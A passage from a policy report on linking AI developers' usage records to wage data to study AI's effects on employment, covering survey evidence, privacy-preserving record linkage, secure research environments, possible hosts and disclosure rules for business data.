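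Anthropic can compare what people do with what they expect to happen by linking their survey answers to their sessions. It invites a random sample of people whose personal accounts are at least two weeks old to take a monthly survey (Anthropic, 2026). For the first results, it linked about 9,700 people's answers to up to 20 randomly selected sessions per person, excluding anyone with fewer than five sessions.

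People who handed whole tasks to Claude more often were more optimistic about AI's effect on their pay and their chances of finding a new job. About 10 percent of all respondents thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, and they were more worried about junior colleagues. Respondents also said AI could do more of their work than Anthropic's observed exposure scores implied, perhaps because the survey mostly reached keen users.

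The sample was very different from the workforce. Only 12 percent were women, and about 30 percent worked in computing and mathematical occupations, compared with 4 percent of US workers. Everyone surveyed had a Claude account, so the study couldn't compare them with non-users. Optimistic people may also be more willing to delegate to AI in the first place. Anthropic invites different people each month, so the survey as designed can't show whether those who expected to lose their jobs later did.

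Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study includes the outcomes that the developers' studies lack. Statistics Denmark selected workers from its registers and invited them to take a survey through the digital mailbox that every Dane has. Because it had each person's identification number, it could match every respondent to the wage records without guessing from names or addresses. For the 2024 survey, it invited 115,000 people in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers. About 25,000 of them responded, from 7,000 workplaces.

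The researchers compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release. They found no average effect on earnings or recorded hours up to December 2024, and their estimates ruled out average effects larger than 2 percent. The result also held for daily users and for people who said chatbots made them much more productive.

Chatbot users were somewhat more likely to have changed occupation. Earnings for the users who did grew 12 percentage points more than those of other employed workers, but these users were too few to affect the average. AI may not have caused these differences, since more ambitious workers may be more likely both to try a chatbot and to look for a better job.

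This is the strongest evidence so far on individual workers, but it has limits. Fewer than a quarter of the people invited took part, and the survey covered only 11 occupations. The pay data end in 2024, before most of the recent growth in AI agents that can carry out long tasks by themselves. Comparing users with non-users would also miss any change that affected both equally, such as lower pay for all accountants because clients could now do simple bookkeeping with AI.

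The researchers also compared workplaces, and found that by the end of 2024 employment had changed no differently at those encouraging chatbot use than at the rest. The central bank's adopters, by contrast, were about 6 percent below trend two years after adoption. Both teams used very high-quality Danish wage records, so their disagreement probably comes from how they defined adoption, which firms they included and what they compared those firms with, and matching more people would not settle it.

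Developers' logs would improve the Danish design by showing when a person started using AI and how much they used it, without relying on memory. But one developer's logs cover only its own customers, while the survey covers every chatbot and includes people who use none. A good person-level study would therefore need both a survey and logs, even if it had perfect wage records.

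## How can two organisations match records without revealing them to each other?

Cryptography lets two organisations find the people who appear in both their files without showing each other the files, but only if both files contain the same identifier. An AI developer may have an Anchorage accountant's email address, phone number and the name on their payment card. Alaska's wage file lists the accountant's name, Social Security number and employer. Only the name appears in both records, and many people may share it.

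### The missing bridge

Linking the two files requires a bridge file, a table showing which email addresses and phone numbers belong to which Social Security number. A weaker bridge could use names, birth dates and home postcodes. OpenAI collects birth dates, and a developer may have a postcode from a payment card. Wage records usually have neither birth dates nor postcodes, so the bridge would have to supply both. Any bridge will also produce some false matches, because the name on the card may be a parent's or an employer's.

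A statistical agency is probably the best organisation to hold the bridge between email addresses and Social Security numbers. The Census Bureau already converts names and Social Security numbers into anonymous identifiers for its tables of graduates' earnings, so it would learn less from the bridge than an organisation that doesn't already handle such data. But the Bureau may not have people's current email addresses. Data brokers are more likely to have them, but they have a commercial reason to keep and reuse whatever they learn. Users could supply the link themselves by entering their Social Security number on the agency's website, but probably few would, and they might not be typical. The Danish researchers avoided the problem by starting with people in government registers and asking them about their AI use.

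The organisation that does the matching doesn't need to see pay or conversations. *Information Leakage in Data Linkage* (Christen, Schnell and Vidanage, 2025) describes how agencies can divide the work. A linkage unit receives names and other identifying details and returns a list of matching record numbers. A separate team uses that list to join the remaining data without seeing any names. But the linkage unit still sees the name of every AI user on the developer's list. Privacy-preserving record linkage can hide the names from the linkage unit too. It matches records about the same person across organisations without either organisation showing the other its identifiers.

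### Hashes and secret keys

The simplest way to hide an identifier is to replace it with a hash, a fixed-length code that a standard formula calculates from any piece of text. The same email address always gives the same code, so two organisations can compare codes instead of addresses. Nobody can run the formula backwards, but an attacker can hash guesses and check whether the codes match. There are only a billion possible nine-digit Social Security numbers, and an ordinary computer can hash them all within minutes, then look up every code on the shared list. Email addresses are harder to guess, but an attacker can hash the many millions that have leaked from other websites. Sending a plain hashed list is therefore not much safer than sending the original list.

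The two organisations can add the same secret key to every identifier before hashing it, then send the resulting codes to a third party that doesn't have the key. The third party learns which codes match, but it can't work out whose they are by hashing guessed identifiers and comparing the results.

This arrangement still requires the organisations to trust each other and the third party. If the third party gets the key from either organisation, it can run the guessing attack on both lists. Either organisation can run the attack on the other's list if it obtains the other's codes. OpenAI's clean room, which also matched coded identifiers, required similar trust in the vendor. If the organisations hash surnames as a separate field, the third party can guess without the key that the most common code in an American file stands for Smith.

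Matching hashed names also requires identical spelling, since "Eliott" and "Elliott" give unrelated codes. One remedy, proposed for Britain's Office for National Statistics, was a table of similarity scores between coded names. However, an attacker can identify the names by calculating scores for ordinary names and looking for the same pattern in the table. *Vulnerabilities in the use of similarity tables in combination with pseudonymisation* (2017) describes an attack that recovered more than 90 percent of names when the attacker knew 90 percent of the table.

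### Bloom filters

Organisations around the world now handle spelling differences with Bloom filters, according to *Embedding based Encoding Scheme for Privacy Preserving Record Linkage* (2025). A Bloom filter turns a name into a row of zeros and ones:

1. Software splits the name into overlapping pairs of letters. "Eliott" gives el, li, io, ot and tt, and "Elliott" gives the same five plus ll.
2. The software starts with a row of, say, 1,000 zeros. For each letter pair, several keyed hash functions pick positions in the row, and the software changes those positions to ones.
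3. A linkage unit compares the rows from the two organisations. Names that share letter pairs have ones in the same places.

A common measure of similarity is twice the number of shared items divided by the total number in both names. If the items are pairs of adjacent letters, "Eliott" and "Elliott" score 2 × 5 ÷ 11, or 0.91. "Elliott" and "Miller" share only "ll" and score 0.18. The linkage unit, which would see only zeros and ones, might accept any two records that score above 0.8 as a match.

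Those patterns can still reveal names, because common names produce common patterns. *Multi-Layer Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage with Clerical Review based on gradual information disclosure* (2024) points out that an attack based on this needs an uncoded list very similar to the coded one, which limits its practical relevance. That requirement gives wage records little protection because they cover nearly every employee, so an attacker could use a voter roll or a marketing file as the similar list.

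Organisations can make the attack harder by folding the row in half and recording only whether the two halves differ at each position. They can also put a person's name, birth date and address into a single row, though this can make matching less accurate.

### Private set intersection

Private set intersection is a cryptographic protocol that lets two parties find the entries they share without learning anything about the rest. One common version uses the fact that raising a number to two powers, one after the other, gives the same result in either order.

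Suppose an accountant's identifier is in both files and hashes to 4. The developer's secret exponent is 3 and the agency's is 5. Both calculate modulo 23, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23.

1. The developer calculates 4³ = 64, which leaves 18, and sends 18 to the agency.
2. The agency raises 18 to the power of 5, which leaves 3.
3. The agency calculates 4⁵ = 1,024, which leaves 12, and sends 12 to the developer.
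4. The developer calculates 12³ = 1,728, which also leaves 3.

$$(4^3)^5\equiv(4^5)^3\equiv 3 \pmod{23}$$

Both routes end at 3, so the entries match, and neither party has shown the other the identifier. An identifier that hashed to 9 would end at 6 by either route, so it would not match.

With numbers this small, either party could find the other's exponent by trial and error. Real systems use far larger groups of numbers, where nobody knows a practical way to find the exponent. The agency can still hash a guessed email address, but it can't apply the developer's exponent to the result, so it can't look the guess up in the developer's list. But it could add guessed addresses to its own list before the matching starts, so each party needs some assurance that the other's list is genuine.

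Even when both parties are honest, the basic protocol reveals too much for this purpose. The agency learns which workers use the AI service if it receives the matches, and the developer learns which of its customers are on a payroll if the matches go to it instead.

A variant avoids this by returning only a count and a sum. The agency attaches each worker's pay to their disguised identifier, using a form of encryption that lets the developer add the numbers without reading them. The agency also shuffles the developer's disguised list before returning it, so the developer can see how many entries match but not which customers they belong to. The developer adds up the encrypted pay for the matches and sends the total back to the agency, the only party that can decrypt it.

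Suppose that 150 of the developer's 200 accountancy users in Anchorage match, and that their pay for the quarter totals $3 million, an average of $20,000. The developer hasn't learnt anyone's pay, and the agency hasn't learnt which accountants use AI. This method would be enough for a simple quarterly table, though both parties would still need a shared identifier, spelled the same way in both sets of records. Following people's pay over several years, or comparing similar users and non-users, takes more complex calculations.

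### Estonia's tax and education records

Secure multiparty computation is a cryptographic method for computing a result from several parties' data while keeping each party's input hidden. In 2015, Estonian statisticians used it to find out whether IT students were dropping out because companies hired them too early. Forty-three percent of the students who enrolled in IT courses between 2006 and 2012 had quit by the end of 2012. The education ministry knew who had dropped out and the tax board knew who had jobs, but tax secrecy law made it hard to combine their records.

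In *Students and Taxes*, Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues (2016) describe how the study got round this with software from Cybernetica, the company where they worked. The ministry and the tax board split every value into three random-looking numbers that add up to it, and sent each number to a different server. Monthly pay of €1,500, for example, might become 48,210, 91,377 and −138,087. Cybernetica ran one server, and two government bodies, the Information System Authority and the finance ministry's IT centre, ran the others.

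To add two people's pay, each server adds the numbers it holds, and the total appears only when the servers' results are combined. Matching records is much slower because the servers have to exchange many messages to compare values that none of them can see.

The study used 10,495,760 tax records and 623,361 education records. Preparing and joining them took 384 hours and 35 minutes, or 16 days, and adding up people's monthly incomes took more than half of that time. A laboratory test with more records had taken 60 hours on a local network, which suggests slow connections between the servers caused much of the delay. Bogdanov and colleagues thought better software could make the slowest steps up to ten times faster.

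Analysts also found it hard to spot mistakes in data they couldn't see. The software initially treated most students as having no income, because it discarded a person's whole income if one part was missing. Correcting this took six days of computing, and then eight more because an analyst ran the old version again. For a while, the analysis also used the wrong codes for students' status, such as graduated or quit. The resulting charts looked plausible, so nobody noticed until late in the study. By then there wasn't time to redo them all before the servers went offline, so the final report left some out.

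The results gave little support to the universities' theory. IT undergraduates were no more likely to work than other undergraduates, though IT master's students worked more than their peers.

The statisticians also ran the study using the tax board's usual method, which leaves people out when fewer than three share the same combination of traits. It removed 10 to 30 percent of the students, depending on the group, and changed estimates of how many worked by 4 to 13 percent. *Using k-anonymization for registry data* (Anspal, Kaska and Seppo, 2017) also reports substantial differences between the two methods. In a study of AI and jobs, the encrypted method could therefore keep people in unusual occupations whom a minimum group size would remove.

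Estonia had two advantages that an American study would lack. Both files contained the same personal ID, so no other identifier was needed to match them. The ministry also simplified the work by sending the students' IDs directly to the tax board, unencrypted. An AI developer that did the same would reveal its customer list to a tax authority.

### Boston's wage-gap study

The Boston Women's Workforce Council, which works with the mayor's office and local employers, wanted to measure pay gaps without seeing any one company's payroll. In its study, each employer adds up its staff's pay by sex, ethnicity and type of job, and encryption hides those totals. The study doesn't match individuals between organisations.

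*Secure Multi-Party Computation for Analytics Deployed as a Lightweight Web Application* (Lapets, Volgushev and colleagues, 2016) explains how to add up companies' pay data without revealing any one company's figure. Suppose one company pays its female managers $3 million and another pays $5 million. The first adds a random $41 million and the second a random $72 million. Boston University receives the disguised totals of $44 million and $77 million, which add up to $121 million. The council receives only the random numbers, which add up to $113 million. Subtracting the second sum from the first gives the true total of $8 million. The real system calculates nothing until at least five companies take part.

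In 2017, the study covered 166,705 employees at 114 companies, about 16 percent of the Greater Boston workforce. Lapets, Jansen and colleagues report in *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities* that for every dollar white men earned, white women earned 75 cents, Asian women 71, Black women 52 and Hispanic women 49. The latest results, in Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026), cover 125,000 employees at 101 organisations. The overall gap between men and women fell from 21 cents in 2023 to 12 cents in 2025. Employers volunteer for the study, so changes in which employers took part may explain some of the fall.

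The computing is easy because it is mostly addition. Employers usually have about two weeks to submit their figures through a web browser. Persuading them to take part was much harder, and the project took two years from conception to launch, according to *PETs in Practice* (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024).

The university and the council could recover every company's figures if they pooled their data. The main deterrents are damage to their reputations and the risk of lawsuits. Some employers insisted on a non-disclosure agreement anyway, and Lapets and colleagues suggest a "non-collusion agreement" with civil penalties instead. An AI study could also reduce the risk of collusion by using operators with opposing interests, such as a trade union and an employers' association.

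Hidden figures are hard to correct. In 2018, the same team helped nine companies add up their spending with minority-owned businesses, and one company's figure exceeded the system's limit of about 4.3 billion. The team raised the limit without seeing the figure, but Lapets and colleagues warn that it is often impossible to recover from a wrong entry.

Massachusetts has chosen Boston University to extend the method to employers across the state with 100 or more staff, according to Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts*. A state could use a similar system to ask employers how many of their staff use AI, how many don't, and the total pay of each group. The system wouldn't need a bridge file or a developer's logs. But employers would have to record which workers use AI, and that could harm workers' privacy more than the study would.

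### The 2025 test by two US agencies

The closest American test of private matching linked two government surveys that had never shared data: the National Center for Health Statistics' health survey and the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' census of new research doctorates. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2025) describe the project in *Utilizing Privacy Preserving Record Linkage (PPRL) to Link Data*. Their employers, HealthVerity and Mathematica, carried it out under contract.

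Each agency ran HealthVerity's software on its own computers to turn names, birth dates, postcodes and other details into keyed hashes. A cloud company generated the key, and HealthVerity had no access to it. HealthVerity then compared the hashes with its master patient list, a commercial file covering most of the US population, and gave each person an anonymous identifier. The survey answers went separately to a secure facility, where Mathematica joined records that had the same identifier. The master list was the bridge file, because HealthVerity matched each survey to the list instead of directly to the other survey.

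| Result | Health survey | Doctorate survey | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows processed | 295,772 | 531,786 | 827,558 |
| Matched to someone on the master list | 258,630 | 469,019 | 727,649 |
| Given a new identifier | 22,157 | 18,934 | 41,091 |
| Given no identifier | 14,985 | 43,833 | 58,818 |

The project reported a combined match rate of 92.89 percent, but this is a poor measure of how well the surveys matched each other. It includes people who received a new identifier because they weren't on the list. Without them, the rate is 87.9 percent. Meyer and colleagues say that fewer health survey records than expected linked to a doctorate, but don't give the number.

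They also couldn't establish how many of the links were correct. Some people appeared in several rows under different versions of their name, and the software gave a large proportion of these people more than one identifier. The contractors couldn't find out why because HealthVerity had destroyed the hashes, as the data-sharing agreement required, before Mathematica checked the results. As a partial check, Mathematica looked at whether people who linked to a doctorate had reported one in the health survey. But the doctorate data began in 2012, so someone who earned a doctorate before then would correctly fail to link.

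The paperwork was a major obstacle. The data-sharing agreement took about ten months and each agency's software licence took about four. HealthVerity already had security approval from the health department, but the agencies decided that the project needed separate approval. An AI developer and 50 state wage agencies would have to negotiate many more agreements.

The project described by Meyer and colleagues showed that two agencies can link data without exchanging names. They call it a resounding success, but it provides no good evidence that the links were accurate. Anyone running a future project should test the matching on a sample whose correct matches they already know, and keep the hashes until they have checked the results.

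### Why private matching doesn't make the results safe

These methods all protect the records that go into a calculation, but the result can still expose someone. Suppose only one of the developer's users in a small town matches the wage file. The agency decrypts a wage total of $26,000, finds the one worker there with that pay, and learns that this person uses AI.

Subtraction can also reveal one person's pay in a larger group. If the developer repeated the Anchorage calculation without one of the accountants, any fall in the published total would be that person's pay. Boston's five-company minimum has a similar weakness, since four companies that pool their figures can calculate the fifth's from the total.

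If the method produces a joined file of individuals, a colleague could still recognise someone in it by their age, job and pay, even if the identifiers were encrypted during matching.

The parties can reduce these risks by agreeing in advance which questions they will ask and adding noise to the answers. The servers can add the noise before anyone sees the exact result. The Estonian software could already add noise this way in 2015, but the researchers left it off because they wanted to show how accurate encrypted analysis could be.

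## Where could linked records be analysed, and who should run the place?

Cryptography can hide identifiers during matching, but a study that follows people's pay for several years still needs somewhere to analyse the linked records of individuals. The usual place is a trusted research environment, a secure facility where approved researchers analyse sensitive records and every output is checked before it leaves. These facilities are common, and the one run by Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) had 868 active projects in July 2026.

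ONS and many other operators follow a set of rules called the Five Safes. In a study of AI use and accountants' pay, they would work like this:

- Safe projects: the research must be ethical and benefit the public. A study of whether AI affects accountants' pay could qualify, but an employer's request to find out which of its staff use AI could not.
- Safe people: only trained and accredited researchers get access.
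- Safe settings: they work through secure technology, from approved locations.
- Safe data: the operator removes names and other direct identifiers first.
- Safe outputs: someone checks that the results don't identify anybody.

The rules make up for one another's weaknesses. For example, a colleague could still recognise someone in a file without names, so the operator also has to control who sees the file and what they take out of it.

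### One project from application to result

The main American environment is the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, a network of secure rooms connected to the Census Bureau's computers. Suppose an economist wants to know whether employers hired fewer people under 25 in the counties and industries where AI use was heaviest. A developer has agreed to supply a table of usage by county and industry, and the Census Bureau holds the wage records. The project would go through these steps:

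1. The economist applies through a portal shared by the federal statistical agencies, lists every dataset and explains how the work would benefit the Census Bureau. Reviews involving one agency took an average of 53 days in 2025, according to NCSES's *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026). Applications that also needed outside approval, for example from a state government, have averaged 196 days since the portal opened in 2022.
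2. The economist gets security clearance, which typically takes three months according to MRDC, the centre at the University of Michigan. The duty of confidentiality lasts for life, and breaking it can bring a $250,000 fine, five years in prison or both.
3. The developer signs an agreement covering its table, and Census Bureau staff load the table into the project. The economist has no way to load it.
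4. The economist works at a terminal with no hard drive and no internet connection. Some projects qualify for remote access.
5. The economist submits the results, along with the number of people or firms behind each estimate. FSRDC's *The Researcher Handbook* (2026) advises allowing at least six weeks for the check.

If states have to approve the use of their wage records, these typical times add up to about 11 months, not counting the analysis. Centres usually charge $15,000 to $20,000 per project per year, according to PFSRDC's *Data Access Fees*, though some universities cover the fee for their own researchers.

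The economist might also struggle to publish local results. The centres often require added noise in results for any area with fewer people than Wyoming, the least populous state. Anchorage has about half as many people, so figures for its accountants could need added noise. The handbook dates from February 2026, four months before the Commerce Department's noise ban. If officials apply the ban to researchers' results too, they may have to round or withhold local figures instead.

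The centres favour statistical models over large tables, and they won't release results outside a project's approved scope. A project can expand its scope at most twice. These rules suit a study with a fixed question, but they would hinder regular monitoring for effects that nobody predicted. An agency's own staff would be better placed to do that monitoring.

Britain's service is faster. According to ONS, approval took an average of 56 working days in the year to September 2026, including the time researchers spent answering queries. Setting up the data took another 33, for a total of about four months. Researchers can bring in outside data with permission, but they can't import machine learning models, so a developer would have to label its conversations before sending them. ONS's checks on results have also sometimes been slow. An older notice, *Service updates*, put the average at close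 to 15 working days.

### How much to trust the researcher

Denmark gives researchers more freedom. They log in remotely and release their own results once software has scanned each file for anything that resembles individual records. If the software flags a file, the researcher must explain what it contains. According to Statistics Denmark's *Transferring of analysis results*, staff investigate the flagged files and inspect a sample of the others, but researchers don't have to wait for these checks.

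Penalties partly offset this freedom. Someone who deliberately tries to identify a person in the data faces a three-month suspension, and everyone else on the project loses access to it for the same period. Under Statistics Denmark's *Sanction rules*, a third breach at an institution within two years, even a minor one, shuts out all its researchers for three months, so universities have a strong reason to supervise their staff.

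OpenSAFELY, a British platform for research on patients' health records, keeps researchers from working with the records directly. According to the Bennett Institute (2025), the Oxford group behind the platform, researchers write their code on randomly generated dummy data, and the platform then runs the finished code on the real records. Two trained checkers review the resulting tables and charts before release.

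| Environment | Can researchers see individual records? | Who checks results? | Typical wait for results |
|---|---|---|---|
| US research data centres | Yes, in a secure room or sometimes remotely | Census Bureau staff | At least 6 weeks |
| ONS | Yes, from approved locations | ONS staff | About 15 working days in an older notice |
| Statistics Denmark | Yes, remotely | The researcher and scanning software, with later checks by staff | None |
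| OpenSAFELY | No | Two trained checkers | Usually under 7 days |

OpenSAFELY's design is the most attractive for linked AI and wage records because researchers never see individual rows, so they can't recognise a neighbour in the data. But it works best when the platform's staff know the data well, since researchers, like the analysts in the Estonian study, can't look through the records to find out why a result seems odd.

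### Failures and the evidence on checking

UK Biobank, which holds health information on about 500,000 volunteers, had two serious failures in 2026. In March, *The Guardian* found that researchers had accidentally published volunteers' data online dozens of times. One file contained hospital diagnoses for more than 400,000 people. According to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*, a reporter found one volunteer's records using only their month and year of birth and details of a major operation.

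UK Biobank replied that this was not a failure of confidentiality, because the volunteer had given the reporter those details. That is a weak defence, since relatives and colleagues often know such things anyway. Wage records would be even easier to search this way. A manager knows when each employee started and what they earn, which would be enough to find most of them in a file without names.

In April, UK Biobank found its data for sale on a Chinese website. It traced the listings to people who had exported individual records from its research platform, including a temporary hospital employee who had got in through a registered researcher's account (UK Biobank, 2026). It suspended all access while it investigated. Researchers had to follow rules about the data, but the platform did not stop them from exporting records. UK Biobank plans to add automated export checks around the end of 2026.

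Other environments have relied on rules without enforcing them. *The challenges of replication* describes one in Greater Manchester where a second analyst had to check all results before export, but the system did not stop researchers from skipping the check.

The evidence on how quickly checkers work is much better than the evidence on what they miss. OpenSAFELY received 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022 and answered 91 percent of them within seven days, according to the Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023). In a sample of 75 reviews, about 55 percent took less than ten minutes, and a typical request contained five files. Ten minutes may be enough to check a few simple charts, but it is a short time to work out whether subtracting this month's table from one released last year could reveal someone's data.

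The US centres reduce that risk by tracking everything they release from the same sample, so researchers can't avoid a stricter review by splitting their results into several requests. An operator could also test its checkers by adding tables with known leaks to the real requests and counting how many the checkers catch.

Software can do some of the checking. *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022) describes a tool that separates results with a substantial risk of disclosure from those that need a closer look. A newer prototype, *ReLEAF* (2026), uses an AI reviewer that can approve a result, reject it or answer "unsure". However, the prototype did not require researchers to withhold small cells, so it provides little evidence on whether AI can catch the subtler leaks.

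### Synthetic data and validation servers

Researchers can use dummy data to check whether code runs, but not whether the analysis makes sense. Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate the patterns in a real dataset. A synthetic file might contain 800 invented Anchorage accountants with roughly the right mix of ages and pay. An economist could use it to find mistakes, choose a method and see what the results might look like.

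The economist would then send the code to a validation server, where the agency runs it on the real records, checks the results and returns them. This step is essential because synthetic data contain only the patterns their makers captured. If the makers ignored the connection between age and AI use, the synthetic file would show no connection even if young accountants used AI twice as much as older ones. Synthetic data that matched the real records more closely would be more useful, but could also reveal more about the real people.

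The Czech health service has a system like this, though its staff run the code by hand. *Implementation of a National Synthetic Data Infrastructure for Privacy-Preserving Analytical Workflows* explains that researchers register once and test their code on artificial patient records. Staff run the finished code on the real records and normally withhold or combine groups of fewer than ten. In Britain, ONS has made a synthetic version of its 2020 earnings survey so that researchers can test code before applying for the real data, according to ADR UK.

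The Census Bureau may not be able to do the same for a new AI dataset, because the noise ban also covers synthetic data. Random dummy data that don't imitate real people might be allowed. Either way, the server would need to limit questions so that users couldn't uncover private data by subtracting one answer from another.

A validation server also gives its operator a lot of power. In the Czech system, management must approve final publication. If the same rule applied to a study of AI and jobs, the operator could block a result it disliked.

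### A developer as host

A developer can start a study much faster than a government can. OpenAI opened applications for its Economic Research Exchange on 8 June 2026 and promised decisions by 31 July. Each project gets $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for a research assistant, and access to approved usage data under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI rules out sharing conversations "under any circumstances" (OpenAI, 2026). Hosting the research also helps protect privacy, because the developer doesn't need to give another organisation a copy of its users' records.

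But OpenAI has a stake in the findings. It picks the projects, and although researchers design and carry out their own analysis, they must share interim findings with the company and submit any publication for its review of accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The published terms include neither a veto for OpenAI nor a right for researchers to publish over its objections. That could matter if a study found that ChatGPT had reduced employment among young people.

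The first group has 14 teams, according to OpenAI. Anders Humlum, who co-wrote the Danish study of chatbot users' pay, leads one of them. Denmark doesn't let researchers take individual wage records away, so researchers would have to use Statistics Denmark's computers to link those records to each person's ChatGPT use. OpenAI would need to send data about individual users to Statistics Denmark, so it could not host that study by itself.

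Research can be delayed when a company prepares the data. In 2018 Facebook agreed to supply data to Social Science One, a project in which independent academics would choose the researchers and the company would have no say over their findings. Social Science One describes its safeguards as "collective responsibility", meaning that several people always check what researchers do. Facebook took almost two years to release the main dataset, and in December 2019 the project's European advisers complained publicly about the delays.

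The dataset finally came out in February 2020. It showed how people had viewed and shared about 38 million web links, with noise added under differential privacy. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher, noticed that the figures didn't match a report that Facebook had published separately. In September 2021, after researchers had been using the data for a year and a half, Facebook admitted that it had mistakenly excluded people whose political leanings it couldn't detect, who made up about half of its US users.

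This error did not come from the noise. The academics' independence didn't prevent it, because they could choose the questions but couldn't see how Facebook had drawn the data. Researchers who use OpenAI's data could face the same problem unless someone outside the company can check its samples and labels.

### A statistical agency as host

A statistical agency already has the wage records, so only the developer's data would have to move. The Census Bureau also has long experience matching people across files. By law, it may not use data collected for statistics to make decisions about a particular person or business, and its researchers face prison if they disclose confidential information. A developer could promise its users similar protection, but mainly through a contract and a privacy policy that it can rewrite.

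Political pressure is the main danger. On 1 August 2025, President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after a weak jobs report that also lowered the estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. Trump accused her, without evidence, of rigging the figures. There is no good evidence that the dismissal changed any later statistics, but a future commissioner might hesitate to publish a finding that AI had cut hiring, especially if the president had promised that AI would create jobs.

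Political appointees can also interfere with an agency's methods, as happened with the noise ban. In *2026 Midyear Update*, Pierson, Bowen and colleagues (2026) argue that the ban appears to undermine the authority a 2018 law gives statistical agencies over their own work. They found that only six of the 13 main agencies had permanent heads on 1 July 2026, and that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had lost about a fifth of its staff in two years.

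In July 2025, staff shortages led the Bureau of Labor Statistics to suspend outside researchers' access to all of its restricted data except six datasets from its long-running surveys of young people. NCSES reports that pending and ongoing projects using the suspended data were cancelled, apart from some on fatal injuries at work. Staff shortages could also end a long study of AI and careers, even if it protected privacy well.

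These risks are serious, but they are easier to see than a developer's mistakes. The public knows when a president fires a commissioner, but it took a year and a half for anyone outside Facebook to learn that half of its US users were missing from the data.

### An independent intermediary

A third organisation could in theory protect the research from both the company and the government. Boston University does something like this for employers' pay data, although it receives only encrypted totals. Holding individual records would be much harder. The organisation would need permission from developers and from every state whose wage records it used, as well as secure computers, trained checkers and money that neither side could cut off. It would also create another copy of the data that could be stolen.

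The usual candidate in the United States is the National Secure Data Service. A bipartisan commission proposed it in 2017 to help researchers link government data, and Congress authorised a five-year demonstration in 2022, according to NCSES's *Legislation and Alignment*. The demonstration has since drawn on nearly 40 projects. Its plans include a secure computing environment where approved users could work with restricted data. The administration's AI Action Plan also calls for such an environment.

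So far the service is a set of pilots and tools, without a standing right to collect and link agencies' records. The five-year demonstration could end in 2027, so its future probably depends on Congress. Even a national platform can be short-lived, as happened in Britain. ONS planned to move its researchers to a new Integrated Data Service, but that service stopped taking outside research and its website closed in October 2025, according to ADR UK's *ONS shares an update on the future of the Secure Research Service* (2025). The older service is still running.

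The National Secure Data Service is not independent of the government either. The National Science Foundation manages the demonstration through its statistical agency, and in spring 2026 the oversight committee consisted of officials from ten federal agencies. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) describes that statistical agency as innovative but severely short of staff, and dependent on the foundation for its budget. The service could make linking easier, but it would face much the same political pressure as the Census Bureau.

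An independent body could be more useful supervising the research than storing the records. The Census Bureau could hold the linked file, since it already has the wage data, while an outside board approved the questions and methods and set the publication date before anyone saw a result. The board would also need access to the developer's sampling code. With that kind of access, outside reviewers might have caught Facebook's error before the data was released. Neither the developer nor the government should be able to delay publication except to fix a specific privacy problem, and the board should announce any delay and the reason for it.

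## How can developers' and employers' business information be protected?

Whoever hosts the linked records would hold confidential business information as well as personal data, and methods designed to protect people often protect firms poorly. Statistical agencies usually withhold any total that one or two firms dominate, or merge it with others. A few developers supply most of the AI that people use, so this rule could apply to almost every total in a table of AI use.

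### Why firms are harder to hide

An agency can usually add enough noise to a table to hide one unusual person without doing the table much harm, but it can't do the same for a large employer, which may provide most of the jobs in its area. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (Webb, Protivash and colleagues, 2025) reports that Disneyland Resort has about 36,000 staff in Orange County, California. Enough noise to hide the resort would make the region's job figures meaningless.

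A firm's existence, location and industry are rarely secret, and large firms often publish a rounded headcount. Firms want to hide exact and recent figures, mostly from rivals, who can subtract their own numbers from a total, as the two brewery owners could. Removing company names from the records doesn't solve the problem. Cisneros, Wojan and colleagues (2025), in *Developing Synthetic Microdata Through Machine Learning for Firm-Level Business Surveys*, warn that a file with each firm's detailed industry and postcode would be very useful but reveal individual firms, since anyone could match it to stock-market filings and other public data.

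AI usage records add new kinds of confidential business information. Young proposes software that would infer from a company's ordinary usage logs where its AI roll-out has stalled. He has so far tested it only on invented data, but a competitor, an investor or an AI vendor negotiating a renewal would want that information.

Contracts are another obstacle, because a developer's agreements with business customers usually restrict how it can use their data beyond providing the service. The developer might need each customer's permission to include its data, even in a protected table. If the largest employers in a city refused, the table would be missing its most important firms.

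### Testing a total

Suppose developers A, B and C account for 60, 30 and 10 units of AI use by accountants in one city, where a unit might be a thousand conversations. If an agency publishes the total of 100, B can subtract its own 30 and learn that A has at most 70, only 17 percent above the true figure.

The p-percent rule tests for this. The agency removes the two largest contributions from the total and checks whether the remainder is big enough to hide the largest one. If the total is *T* and the two largest contributions are *x*₁ and *x*₂, the cell fails when

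$$T-x_1-x_2<\frac{p}{100}\,x_1.$$

If *p* is 20, the remainder must be at least 20 percent of 60, or 12. It is only 10, so the agency can't publish the total. The rule treats the second-largest firm as the attacker because it can subtract the most from the total, whereas C could work out only that A has at most 90.

The choice of *p* can change the result. *A layered perturbation method for the protection of tabular outputs*, a Statistics Canada study, used 15. At that setting, the remainder would need to be only 9, and the same cell would pass.

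A dominance rule is simpler. According to *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs*, it requires the largest *N* contributors to supply less than *K* percent of the total. If *N* is 2 and *K* is 85, the three-developer cell fails because A and B supply 90 percent. A cell split 45, 45 and 10 would also fail, even though it passes the p-percent rule at 20 because the second developer could only tell that its rival's figure was at most 55, which is 22 percent too high. The p-percent rule is the better test for AI use because it measures what a competitor could work out.

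### Shares, wider cells and delay

The agency could publish accountancy's share of all AI use in the city instead of the number of units. If the share is 4 percent and nobody knows the city's total, B can't work out A's use. If another table gives the total as 2,500, anyone can multiply the two and get 100. Publishing each developer's share of the market would be much worse, because B knows that its 30 units are 30 percent of the total and could calculate that A's 60 percent is 60 units.

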